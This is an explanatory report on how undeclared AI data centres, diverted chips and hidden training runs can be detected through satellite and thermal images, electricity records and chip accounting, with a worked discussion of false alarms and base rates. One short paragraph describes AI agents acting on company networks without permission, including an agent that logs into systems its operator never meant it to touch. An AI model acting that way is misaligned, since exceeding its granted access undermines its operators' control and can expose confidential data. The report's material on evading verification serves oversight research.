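# Detecting Hidden or Unauthorised AI Activity: What Surveillance and Scanning Can and Cannot Find

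## What hidden AI activity is, and what it means to detect it

Hidden AI activity is AI work that someone conceals from those entitled to know about it, such as a foreign government that has signed a treaty, a regulator, or the company whose network the software runs on. Efforts to detect it borrow from arms control, where states have long monitored each other with satellites and inspectors, and from customs enforcement and computer security.

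Much of the research grew out of proposals for international agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems. Nations are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably check, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the risk that a state that holds back alone will put itself at a strategic disadvantage.

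### Chips, compute and data centres

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, in which computers process huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the model a little at each step. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. Training and inference both consist almost entirely of arithmetic. "Compute" can mean either the amount of arithmetic in a job or the capacity of the machines to do it. The amount in a job is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

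Developers do this arithmetic on specialised chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Because the chips differ in speed, analysts measure a cluster's size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100.

AI rules often apply only above a compute threshold, the amount of compute that triggers a duty to report, accept monitoring or ask permission. For a time, the United States required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). The paper gives the top speed of the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, as 312 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training. At that speed, a training run at the US threshold would take about 10,000 years on one A100, or about a year on 10,000 of them. Real clusters run below their top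 speed, so training would take even longer, and a run of this size is impractical on a few machines.

### Four kinds of hidden activity

An operator can hide an entire data centre. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of the largest sites, counts neighbouring buildings as one AI data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner and run chips specialised for AI. Suppose a state has promised to declare every such site above a threshold but leaves one off its list. Other states would look for it through their intelligence services or through inspectors appointed under the agreement. Agreements of this type are still proposals, but researchers are already studying ways around them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could put "dark compute" on the seabed.

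Ordinary businesses routinely practise a milder form of secrecy. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center* describes Project Sail in Coweta County, Georgia, which was first discussed as a rezoning of rural land for "light industrial" use and is now planned as a campus of nine data centre buildings totalling more than four million square feet. The article does not allege that any rule was broken, and the people looking for clues there are residents.

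Chips can also go missing before they reach any known building. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China without the required export licences. One of the three, a contractor, has since pleaded guilty (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*), while the co-founder pleaded not guilty (NDTV Profit, *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). Federal prosecutors, the FBI and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, pursue such cases for national security reasons. Diverted chips would also matter to anyone policing a future treaty, because they could supply an undeclared data centre.

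Hidden activity can also be an undeclared workload (the job that a set of chips is running) inside a declared data centre. An operator might report 10,000 chips as busy with a public chatbot that needs only 6,000, and use the other 4,000 to train a model above the threshold. A satellite image or a stocktake would show nothing wrong, because the building is known and all the chips are present. Treaty partners and regulators would want to know about such a run, as would an AI company whose own staff started it without approval. Kimpson and colleagues found that measuring the chips' electricity use alone puts only a weak limit on how much computation could be hidden.

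AI software acting on a network without permission is physically the smallest of the four. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. An employee might secretly connect one to the company's mail and customer files through a private account. Security teams call such unapproved use shadow AI. An agent with a legitimate task may also log in to a system that its operator never meant it to touch. Security teams look for both because confidential data can leave the company and because the agent acts with somebody's real access rights. The companies that build and run agents also have reason to look, since the misbehaving software is theirs.

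The treaty literature covers the first three kinds and mostly omits agents. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider only activity that uses thousands of AI chips over several months. They distinguish accounting for the work done in known data centres from finding hidden data centres and large, scattered collections of chips.

### Why large-scale AI is visible at all

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows the physical scale involved. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has computing capacity equivalent to about 199,000 H100s, computing equipment rated at 237 megawatts (MW) and a cost of $9 billion. With cooling and other overheads, a site's total power is typically around 1.3 times that of its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which also equates 1,000 MW with the demand of about a million US homes. By that measure,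 the Omaha site draws as much power as some 300,000 homes.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building or the chips will fail. The cooling equipment is bulky and usually stands on the roof or around the walls. A TechSpot article on Epoch AI's work explains that analysts can identify the type of equipment and count the units and fans in satellite images. The site also needs land, a heavy grid connection, a construction crew and a large number of chips from a few suppliers. Any of these can reveal the site, regardless of what the model inside is for.

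Smaller clusters are harder to see, however, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, near the lower limit of what satellite searches reliably find, and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. A cluster of 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container and draws no more electricity than a mid-size commercial customer.

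Small clusters matter because dangerous models may not always need an enormous cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training will let many separate data centres work in effect as one.

The traces that matter for detecting an unapproved agent are network connections, logins and software activity logs. The physical size of the hardware does not help, because the model behind the agent may well run in a legal data centre on another continent.

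### Detection, false alarms and base rates

A search method's detection probability is the chance that it flags a real violation, and its false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all candidates that are real violations. The base rate is independent of the search method.

Take a country with 1,000,000 candidate buildings, of which 10 are hidden AI sites. The base rate is 0.001%. Suppose a test has a detection probability of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. It will flag 9.5 of the hidden sites on average. It will also flag 0.1% of the 999,990 innocent buildings, which comes to about 1,000. Of roughly 1,010 flags, then, fewer than 1 in 100 is right. In general, with detection probability *d*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of correct flags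 is

*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

When violations are very rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. A better sensor does not easily fix this. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate in the example would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one building in 100,000.

False alarms come from ordinary buildings that share the feature the test detects. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines among the customers whose round-the-clock power demand resembles that of a data centre. The number of lookalikes also grows as the search moves to smaller sites. They cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These figures exclude other types of buildings that resemble data centres.

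The solution is to run a second test on the flagged buildings. The second test must be independent of the first, meaning that an innocent building that set off the first test is no more likely than any other innocent building to set off the second. The table continues the example with a second test of the same quality, both with and without independence.

| Stage | Hidden sites remaining | Innocent buildings remaining | Share that are hidden sites |
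|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After one test | 9.5 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After a second, independent test | 9.0 | about 1 | 90% |
| After a second test that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 9.0 | about 500 | 1.8% |

Two pictures of the same cooling units are not independent tests. A photograph and a thermal image are only partly independent, because a large refrigerated warehouse has chillers on the roof and gives off heat, so it may well set off both. A record of AI chips delivered to the address would be a more independent test, because refrigerated warehouses do not order AI chips. Adding a second test also means missing another half a site on average.

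The 95% in the example is also generous, because researchers can measure detection probability only on sites they already know about, and most of those make no effort to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their estimates for each size of facility assume no deliberate concealment. They add that with concealment, nobody can fully rule out hidden sites even as large as 100,000 H100-equivalents, though these would be difficult to hide.

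### Finding, confirming and proving absence

"Detecting" secret AI projects with satellites or power records can mean any of three tasks, and a method that works well for one can be nearly useless for another.

The task in the example above is to find an unknown site. There are many candidates and very few are real sites, so the method must be practical to run on all of them, and it produces a list of places to examine more closely. Epoch AI first discovers sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, then studies each one through images, permits and company disclosures, as its *Methodology* sets out. Most of its sites have owners who publish something about them, so they are far easier to discover than sites a state wants to keep secret.

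A flag is much more likely to be correct when investigators already suspect the site, because the base rate is higher. If other evidence gives a particular building a 50% chance of being a hidden data centre, a flag from the same test, with its 95% detection rate and 0.1% false-positive rate, raises the probability to 99.9%. With a single building to check, investigators can also use methods they could not apply to a million, such as sending a person to look inside.

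A visit can also fail. According to the indictment in the Super Micro case, the contractor helped stage "dummy" servers in December 2025 and made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect servers supposedly in storage. The real servers had already gone to China, according to The Indian Express. A suspected party may also refuse entry. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others can presume that a refusal indicates a violation, and they suggest that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a breach of procedure.

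Proving that no hidden site exists is the hardest of these tasks and the one a treaty partner cares about most. Koopmanschap and Barten define success in the search for hidden capacity as leaving no facility above the threshold unknown. If there are ten hidden sites and each has a 95% chance of being found, the chance of finding all ten is only about 60%, assuming the misses are independent.

A search that finds nothing needs to be interpreted with the same care. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a rival has one hidden site. They search everywhere, follow up every flag and find nothing. If the search had a 95% chance of finding the site, the probability that one exists falls to about 1%. If it had a 50% chance, the probability is still 11%. Even a survey of every building would have no chance of finding a data centre on the seabed, however sharp the images.

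For this reason some researchers would rather show that nothing is hidden by accounting for every AI chip. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory onwards rather than try to detect secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. If every chip has a known and checked location, none are left over for a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten add that once all new chips go into monitored facilities, a search for hidden chips is needed only at the start of an agreement, to cover existing stock. Software can't be tracked this way, because anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost and no factory counts the copies. A security team that finds no unapproved agents can state which parts of the network it examined and how likely it was to notice one there, but it has no total to check that result against.

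## Finding data centres in satellite images

Satellite images are an obvious first place to look for an undeclared data centre, because one state can photograph another's territory without permission. Most of the published methods come from Epoch AI's map of large AI sites. The map is more useful for understanding what analysts can learn from an image than for estimating how often they would find a secret site.

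### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch AI usually searches satellite images only after a news story or other public lead has narrowed the area. For instance, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked at images of the county and noticed a large patch of newly cleared land, where the buildings matched those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. They have found other sites by chance, such as an Amazon site and a Microsoft site they came across while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio. When images are not enough to confirm a location, the researchers look for an address in permit documents.

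Without a lead, the area to search is far larger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Imaging a country of a million square kilometres once would therefore cost at least $15 million. Governments with their own satellites avoid this cost, but they still need people or software to examine every building. According to the study, analysts probably could not find even hyperscale data centres (those of at least 50 to 100 MW) from images alone, because the buildings may look too generic.

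Checking a known address is much easier than searching for an unknown site. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used satellite and aerial pictures to check that each listed location matched a building that could plausibly be a data centre, but some pictures were out of date, and some addresses could belong to a different building on the same campus.

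An image's resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers, limits what an analyst can recognise. The European Space Agency's free Sentinel-2 images have a resolution of 10 metres, so a cooling fan 5.5 metres across is about half a pixel wide and is not visible. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, the same fan is 11 pixels wide.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
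| Construction progress | Cleared land, then building outlines and roofs | 10 m |
| Data hall | Largest building on the site, often with a flat, pale roof | 50 cm |
| Substation | Grey open lot with transformers, steel frames and cables | 50 cm |
| Gas turbines | Large units in rows, with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes along the hall, without fans | 50 cm |
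| Cooling towers | Rectangular blocks with a few very large fans | 50 cm |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with many small fans | 30 cm or finer, to count the fans |

No single feature proves that a building is a data centre. A building the size of a data hall is probably a warehouse if it has only lorries and loading bays around its edges, and a substation next to a hall may serve neighbouring sites. Appearance also varies by country; in China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, substations are often indoors. Epoch AI therefore looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. It pays most attention to the cooling, which it also uses to estimate the site's size.

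### From fans to megawatts, and from megawatts to chips

Since the cooling plant has to keep up with the heat, its capacity is a rough measure of how much power the computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. From the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it occupies, the model estimates how much heat one unit can remove. Two formulas then give the power:

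*IT power* = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

*Total facility power* = *IT power* × peak PUE

IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must also remove. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has evidence of a different value.

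One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 MW by the standard industry conversion. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

Few sites can be checked this well. Identical cooling equipment can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how the operator runs it, especially the fan speed. Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be up to twice its estimate or as little as half. In practice its errors have been smaller. Its cooling model was almost exactly right in both cases where Epoch AI could obtain the true capacity. Where it had some other reference figure, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118%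 of that figure. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same reference figures, after larger errors at first, so its estimates for new sites may well be less accurate. Epoch AI also estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is probably a fairer guide to their accuracy.

Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment can throw off a power estimate more than miscounting fans. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers and got 1.5 GW. The mistake was easy to catch because that figure was far too high for a building of that size. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside. A building of this design can still house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to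 become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

The last step is to work out how many chips the power could run:

*Number of chips* = *IT power* ÷ (power of one chip × server and network overheads)

An H100 draws about 700 watts. In the Nvidia GB200 system that Epoch AI uses as a reference for other makers' servers, overheads multiply a chip's power by about 1.74. With the same overheads, each H100 would need roughly 1,220 watts, so 100 MW of IT power could run about 82,000 of them.

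An image of the roof does not show which chips are inside, though. Unless a company has disclosed the type, Epoch AI estimates it from its records of who owns which chips, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. The type greatly affects how much compute a site gets from each megawatt. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most power on Epoch AI's current map, with 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100-equivalents, or about 790 per megawatt. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has less power, 946 MW, but more compute, at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,180 per megawatt.

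A site's compute can also grow much faster than its visible equipment. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site's IT power will rise by two thirds by the third quarter of 2028, while its compute will more than quadruple. Counting fans would reveal only the increase in power.

For well-documented sites, Epoch AI can compare its power estimate with other evidence. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. A secret site would have no press statements and probably no public permits, so the analyst might have to rely on the cooling model alone.

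### How much Epoch AI's map covers

Epoch AI estimated that the sites on its map held 15% of all the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide as of November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The other 85% was not necessarily being hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and on those that began operating in 2024 or later, and most of its entries are in the United States.

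Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites on 4 August 2026, and the Epoch AI map now covers 96, with a total of 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's latest estimate of its coverage is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The lower bound is double the figure for November 2025. Epoch AI's methodology dates the latest estimate 3 December 2026, which is still in the future and presumably a mistake.

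The 46% is a measure of coverage, not a detection probability, because Epoch AI did not search a fixed area and count what it missed. Epoch AI also warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. The coverage figure shows that a large share of the world's AI compute can be absent from the most detailed public map even when nobody is trying to hide it.

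### Checking companies' claims

Images are more dependable for checking a site that analysts already know about. The Federation of American Scientists study compared images of two such sites with statements from companies and a local utility.

The first was a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that construction had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows that the foundations were still unfinished, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, according to the study. Khazna first promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by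 April 2025 it expected to finish the "initial project phase" in December 2026.

Ajman also shows how little can be learned from an early image. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, the site consisted of two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. The analyst knew what it would become, but someone searching the country that month would have seen one building site among many. Images of later stages are more informative. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may even show how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold. According to the study, optical images are therefore better suited to following construction than to monitoring a finished site, where there may be little to see except parked vehicles. An analyst who comes to suspect a finished building can still check archived images of its construction.

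The second site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where the analyst identified three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as large as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred that it could supply roughly another 150 MW. This agrees with the utility's statement in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for 150 MW more. That statement was already public when the analyst wrote, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a blind test would have been. Epoch AI's own estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

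The images of Colossus's gas turbines in Memphis had practical consequences. According to the study, xAI's permits covered 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra ones. In July it obtained approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The aerial photographs came from a specially commissioned flight. The study argues that a satellite image could also have revealed the extra turbines, which is plausible for machines of that size, but someone would still have needed a reason to count them.

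### Heim and Pilz's doubts

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, they argued that the number and type of chips and the level of power consumption are difficult to determine from an image. The study accepts that optical images cannot show chips or any other indoor equipment, but argues that the images still give independent evidence of visible infrastructure and construction progress, and allow broad estimates of a data centre's capacity.

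Epoch AI's results on power support the reply. An estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 10 MW one, and a rule with a threshold between the two would need little more. But the estimate is of capacity, the power that the site could draw. Epoch AI puts actual average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, and cooling fans look much the same in a photograph whether the halls below are full or empty.

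Heim and Pilz's objection about chips still stands. Epoch AI can name the likely chips in a Google building because it knows that Google owns the building and roughly what Google has bought. For an undeclared site with an unknown owner and smuggled chips, it would know neither, so its compute estimate could be far off even if its power estimate were perfect.

### Why small sites are hard to see

All these examples are large. The main public test of how detection changes with size used an image classifier, a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to pick out data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

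Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate. A classifier that could find half of all small data centres would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. The perfect score above 10 MW may also overstate the classifier's accuracy. If a sample contained 20 large sites, for example, a classifier that detects only 86% of such sites would still find all 20 about one time in twenty.

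A detection rate also does not count false alarms, which would matter a great deal in a national search. The Federation of American Scientists regards automated detection as still mainly conceptual, because it would need many training images and a reliable way to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW minimum for reliably detecting a site rests on Clymer's analysis alone. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that the open literature does not describe.

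Data centres should become harder to identify at about this size because cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. Below that, operators can use cooling equipment that is common on other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten illustrate the change with US government statistics on commercial buildings.

| Power of the site | Typical cooling equipment | How common similar equipment is on US commercial buildings |
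|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of smaller ones |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a pad | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 0.1 MW | A few outdoor air-conditioning units | Packaged units: 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

A 10 MW AI site needs only about 2,000 m² of floor, which puts it among the smaller buildings. Just 3% of these have a cooling tower, but that is still 30,000 in every million. Central chillers, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider unremarkable, are also on 3% of buildings, so rarity alone cannot explain why the 10 MW site should stand out and the 1 MW site should not. The amount of cooling equipment relative to the building's size is a stronger clue. A tall array of towers beside a 2,000 m² building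 provides far more cooling than a shop or office of that size would need, and it looks different from the small rooftop towers on some ordinary buildings. A few chillers on a building of moderate size look normal.

A 0.1 MW data centre is practically impossible to recognise in satellite images, because its outdoor units resemble the packaged air conditioning on 43% of commercial buildings. Sharper images would not solve this. Drones and aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across and view a building from the side, but they too capture only its exterior. They also need access to the airspace, which a state hiding a data centre can refuse.

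### What thermal images add

An ordinary image shows what equipment a site has. A thermal image can also show which of it is running, because cooling units give off heat when they work. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight over a data centre project in Vineland, where the first building had a capacity of 50 MW and a reported start date of October 2025. Cooling units were already installed across the roof, but they were uniformly cold in the thermal images, and SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but its inference is reasonable, since a running building of that size would have to release tens of megawatts of heat. An estimate based only on the cooling equipment would have counted the building's full capacity.

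A drone needs the same access as an aircraft to fly over a suspected site. Thermal satellites don't need that access, but most produce much coarser images. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* gives the thermal resolution of the US satellite Landsat 8 as 100 metres. Each pixel covers 10,000 m², five times the floor area of the 10 MW site in Koopmanschap and Barten's example, so the building's heat blends with that of its surroundings.

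The British company SatVu launched a much sharper thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. Its best resolution is 3.5 metres, at which the same 2,000 m² building would cover about 160 pixels. That should be enough to distinguish a warm building from its neighbours, though a cooling tower fan 5.5 metres across would still be less than two pixels wide. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, useful signs of activity should be visible at this level of detail, but the study left testing this on data centres to future research.

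SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* goes further, offering investors continuous monitoring that works "24/7, regardless of weather". This is sales copy and should be treated with caution. HotSat-2 can take images at night, but infrared light does not pass through thick cloud, and the underwater data centre paper notes that cloud often leaves gaps in thermal monitoring. A single satellite in low orbit also cannot watch a place continuously, because it sees it only briefly on each pass. Landsat 8 returns to the same spot every 16 days, so one cloudy pass can leave a month between usable images. Gaps of that length matter less for a training run that lasts several months than for a short test of new equipment.

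Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, so they are useful for following construction in rainy regions, but they do not measure heat. A warm roof does not prove that a building is used for AI, since a cryptocurrency mine gives off as much heat as an AI data centre that uses the same amount of power.

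## Electricity use and other physical traces

If a data centre takes its power from the grid, a utility meters it around the clock and in any weather. The meter records how much power the site actually uses, not just its capacity, but it does not show what the customer uses the power for.

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than by night, but a data centre's use hardly varies, so someone searching a utility's records would look for a high, flat load, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain. Over a few seconds the load may be less steady, because the chips in a training run work in step and can pause together to exchange results. Ordinary billing data would probably not show these brief changes, since each reading covers at least several minutes.

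### How distinctive the load is

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) gives the power capacity of an Nvidia server with eight H100s as 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips draw about 130 MW and 10,000 chips about 13 MW, excluding cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten round the figure for 10,000 chips to 10 MW and put 100 chips at about 0.1 MW. The table lists these loads alongside Pilz and Heim's estimates of the number of data centres worldwide in 2023.

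| Cluster | Constant load | Data centres worldwide, 2023 | Other customers with round-the-clock loads of this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | About 130 MW | 110 to 225 above 100 MW | Smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 to 13 MW | 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW | Paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 MW | No separate estimate | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
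| 100 H100s | About 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or telecoms equipment |

Customers that draw 130 MW are rare enough that an investigator with the utility's records could check every one. A 10 MW load still stands out in those records, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that its size alone does not identify an AI site. A 1 MW load is similar to that of a hospital or a large hotel.

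Koopmanschap and Barten write that a 0.1 MW cluster disappears among millions of US businesses with similar loads. "Millions" is probably an exaggeration, because two million customers with a constant load of 0.1 MW would use 200,000 MW, or 44% of average US demand. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on building statistics. The US Energy Information Administration's *Commercial buildings have gotten larger in the United States* counts 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, but that count doesn't measure how much power each one draws. Even with a much lower number, a 0.1 MW cluster would still disappear among similar loads. If one commercial building in a hundred had such a load, there would be 59,000 of them, while Pilz and Heim's figures imply at most about 10,000 US data centres above 0.1 MW.

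Electricity records also give a rough idea of how much computing a site could have done. Wasil and colleagues propose converting energy into FLOP, which takes a formula of this kind:

*FLOP* = (*energy used* ÷ *power per chip*) × *top speed of chip* × *share of top speed achieved*

A site's electricity use can be used to estimate the combined running time of its chips, and from that the amount of computation they have done. A site that draws 130 MW for 100 days uses 312,000 megawatt-hours. An H100 chip can perform at most about 1,000 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training. If the site's chips are H100s running at 40% of that speed, they have done about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the former US reporting threshold of 10²⁶. At 20% of top speed the total would be half as large, and if the building is a cryptocurrency mine it would be zero. Wasil and colleagues accept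 that such coarse estimates may reveal only large violations.

A large violation does not require a large electrical load. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months while drawing no more power than a paper mill.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. They call the two methods independent, although a cold store could set off a false alarm in both.

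### The search for cryptocurrency mines

The closest real test of these ideas is the EIA's attempt to find and measure cryptocurrency mines. A mine is a building full of specialised computers that earn new coins by solving puzzles, and it runs day and night, like an AI data centre. Members of Congress and grid planners wanted to know how much electricity the mines used. The EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) describes two ways to find out.

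The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) first made a top-down estimate, using a University of Cambridge index of the electricity used by Bitcoin mining worldwide. The index assumes a typical mix of mining machines and owners who run them only when it is profitable. Its estimate for 2023 ranged from 67 to 240 terawatt-hours (TWh, or millions of megawatt-hours). The EIA multiplied this range by the US share of mining, about 38% according to a figure that was already two years old, and got 25 to 91 TWh, or 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity demand.

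The EIA also counted mines one by one, using trade publications, company accounts, news articles, internet searches and miners' replies to letters from Congress. It found 137 mines and could establish the maximum power of 101 of them, which totalled 10,275 MW. It had both a location and a capacity for only 52. Assuming that the 101 mines ran at 80% of capacity, the EIA estimated that they used about 70 TWh a year.

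That falls within the range from the first method, but the range is so wide that a total of 30 TWh would also fit. The 80% figure came from a few mines, and the count left out 36 mines of unknown capacity and any the EIA didn't know about.

The EIA found the 137 mines by reading about them, and none of this work involved searching customers' bills for flat loads. The agency named the difficulty of identifying mines among millions of customers as one of the main obstacles. A secret AI project would leave much less to read, and it would have no equivalent of the Cambridge index, which uses Bitcoin's public ledger to estimate roughly how much computing all the miners are doing together.

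Even a known load can be hard to interpret. Two of the largest cryptocurrency mines, each able to draw up to 500 MW, stand on the site of a former aluminium smelter in Rockdale, Texas, so one constant industrial load replaced another. Miners often cut their use when electricity prices peak, which might help distinguish them from AI sites, but an AI operator could do the same.

To get better figures, the EIA obtained emergency approval in January 2024 for a compulsory monthly survey of cryptocurrency miners. It stopped the survey after two mining companies sued, claiming that it was rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters. China cracked down on mining in 2021, but the EIA cites reports that some mines may have kept operating. If so, even a government with authority over the country's utilities did not shut down every mine, though it may have knowingly tolerated some.

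### Who holds the records

Outsiders have to estimate data centres' electricity use without meter readings. The 2026 study of US hyperscale data centres that checked site locations against satellite pictures also estimated the electricity use of 403 sites. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity* explains that the researchers multiplied each site's maximum power by the hours in a year and an assumed rate of use. For Virginia, this came to about 15% of the state's electricity sales, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. Dominion Energy, the largest seller of electricity in Virginia, estimated that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its subsidiary there sold. The gap shows how much an outside count can leave out, but it doesn't measure the study's error, because the percentages cover different areas and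 the study included only the larger sites. US government statistics on electricity sales usually don't show data centres' share, because they divide customers only into broad groups such as commercial and industrial.

Surveys of data centre operators have had mixed results. When the EIA tried to survey 50 data centres as part of its 2018 building statistics, only 26% responded, and it had no reliable list of data centres to choose from, according to its *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021). Texas also got few responses at first. Martinez (2026), in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*, reported that less than a third of the companies had answered.

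In August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered an audit of large new data centres and paused their grid connections until the audit was complete. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, sent more than 250 questions to 461 projects that had requested at least 25 MW, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). This time 95% answered, as KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports. Developers waiting for a grid connection have a strong reason to reply. But by 3 December only six projects had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers, and ERCOT thought this was partly because developers were reluctant to reveal exact locations.

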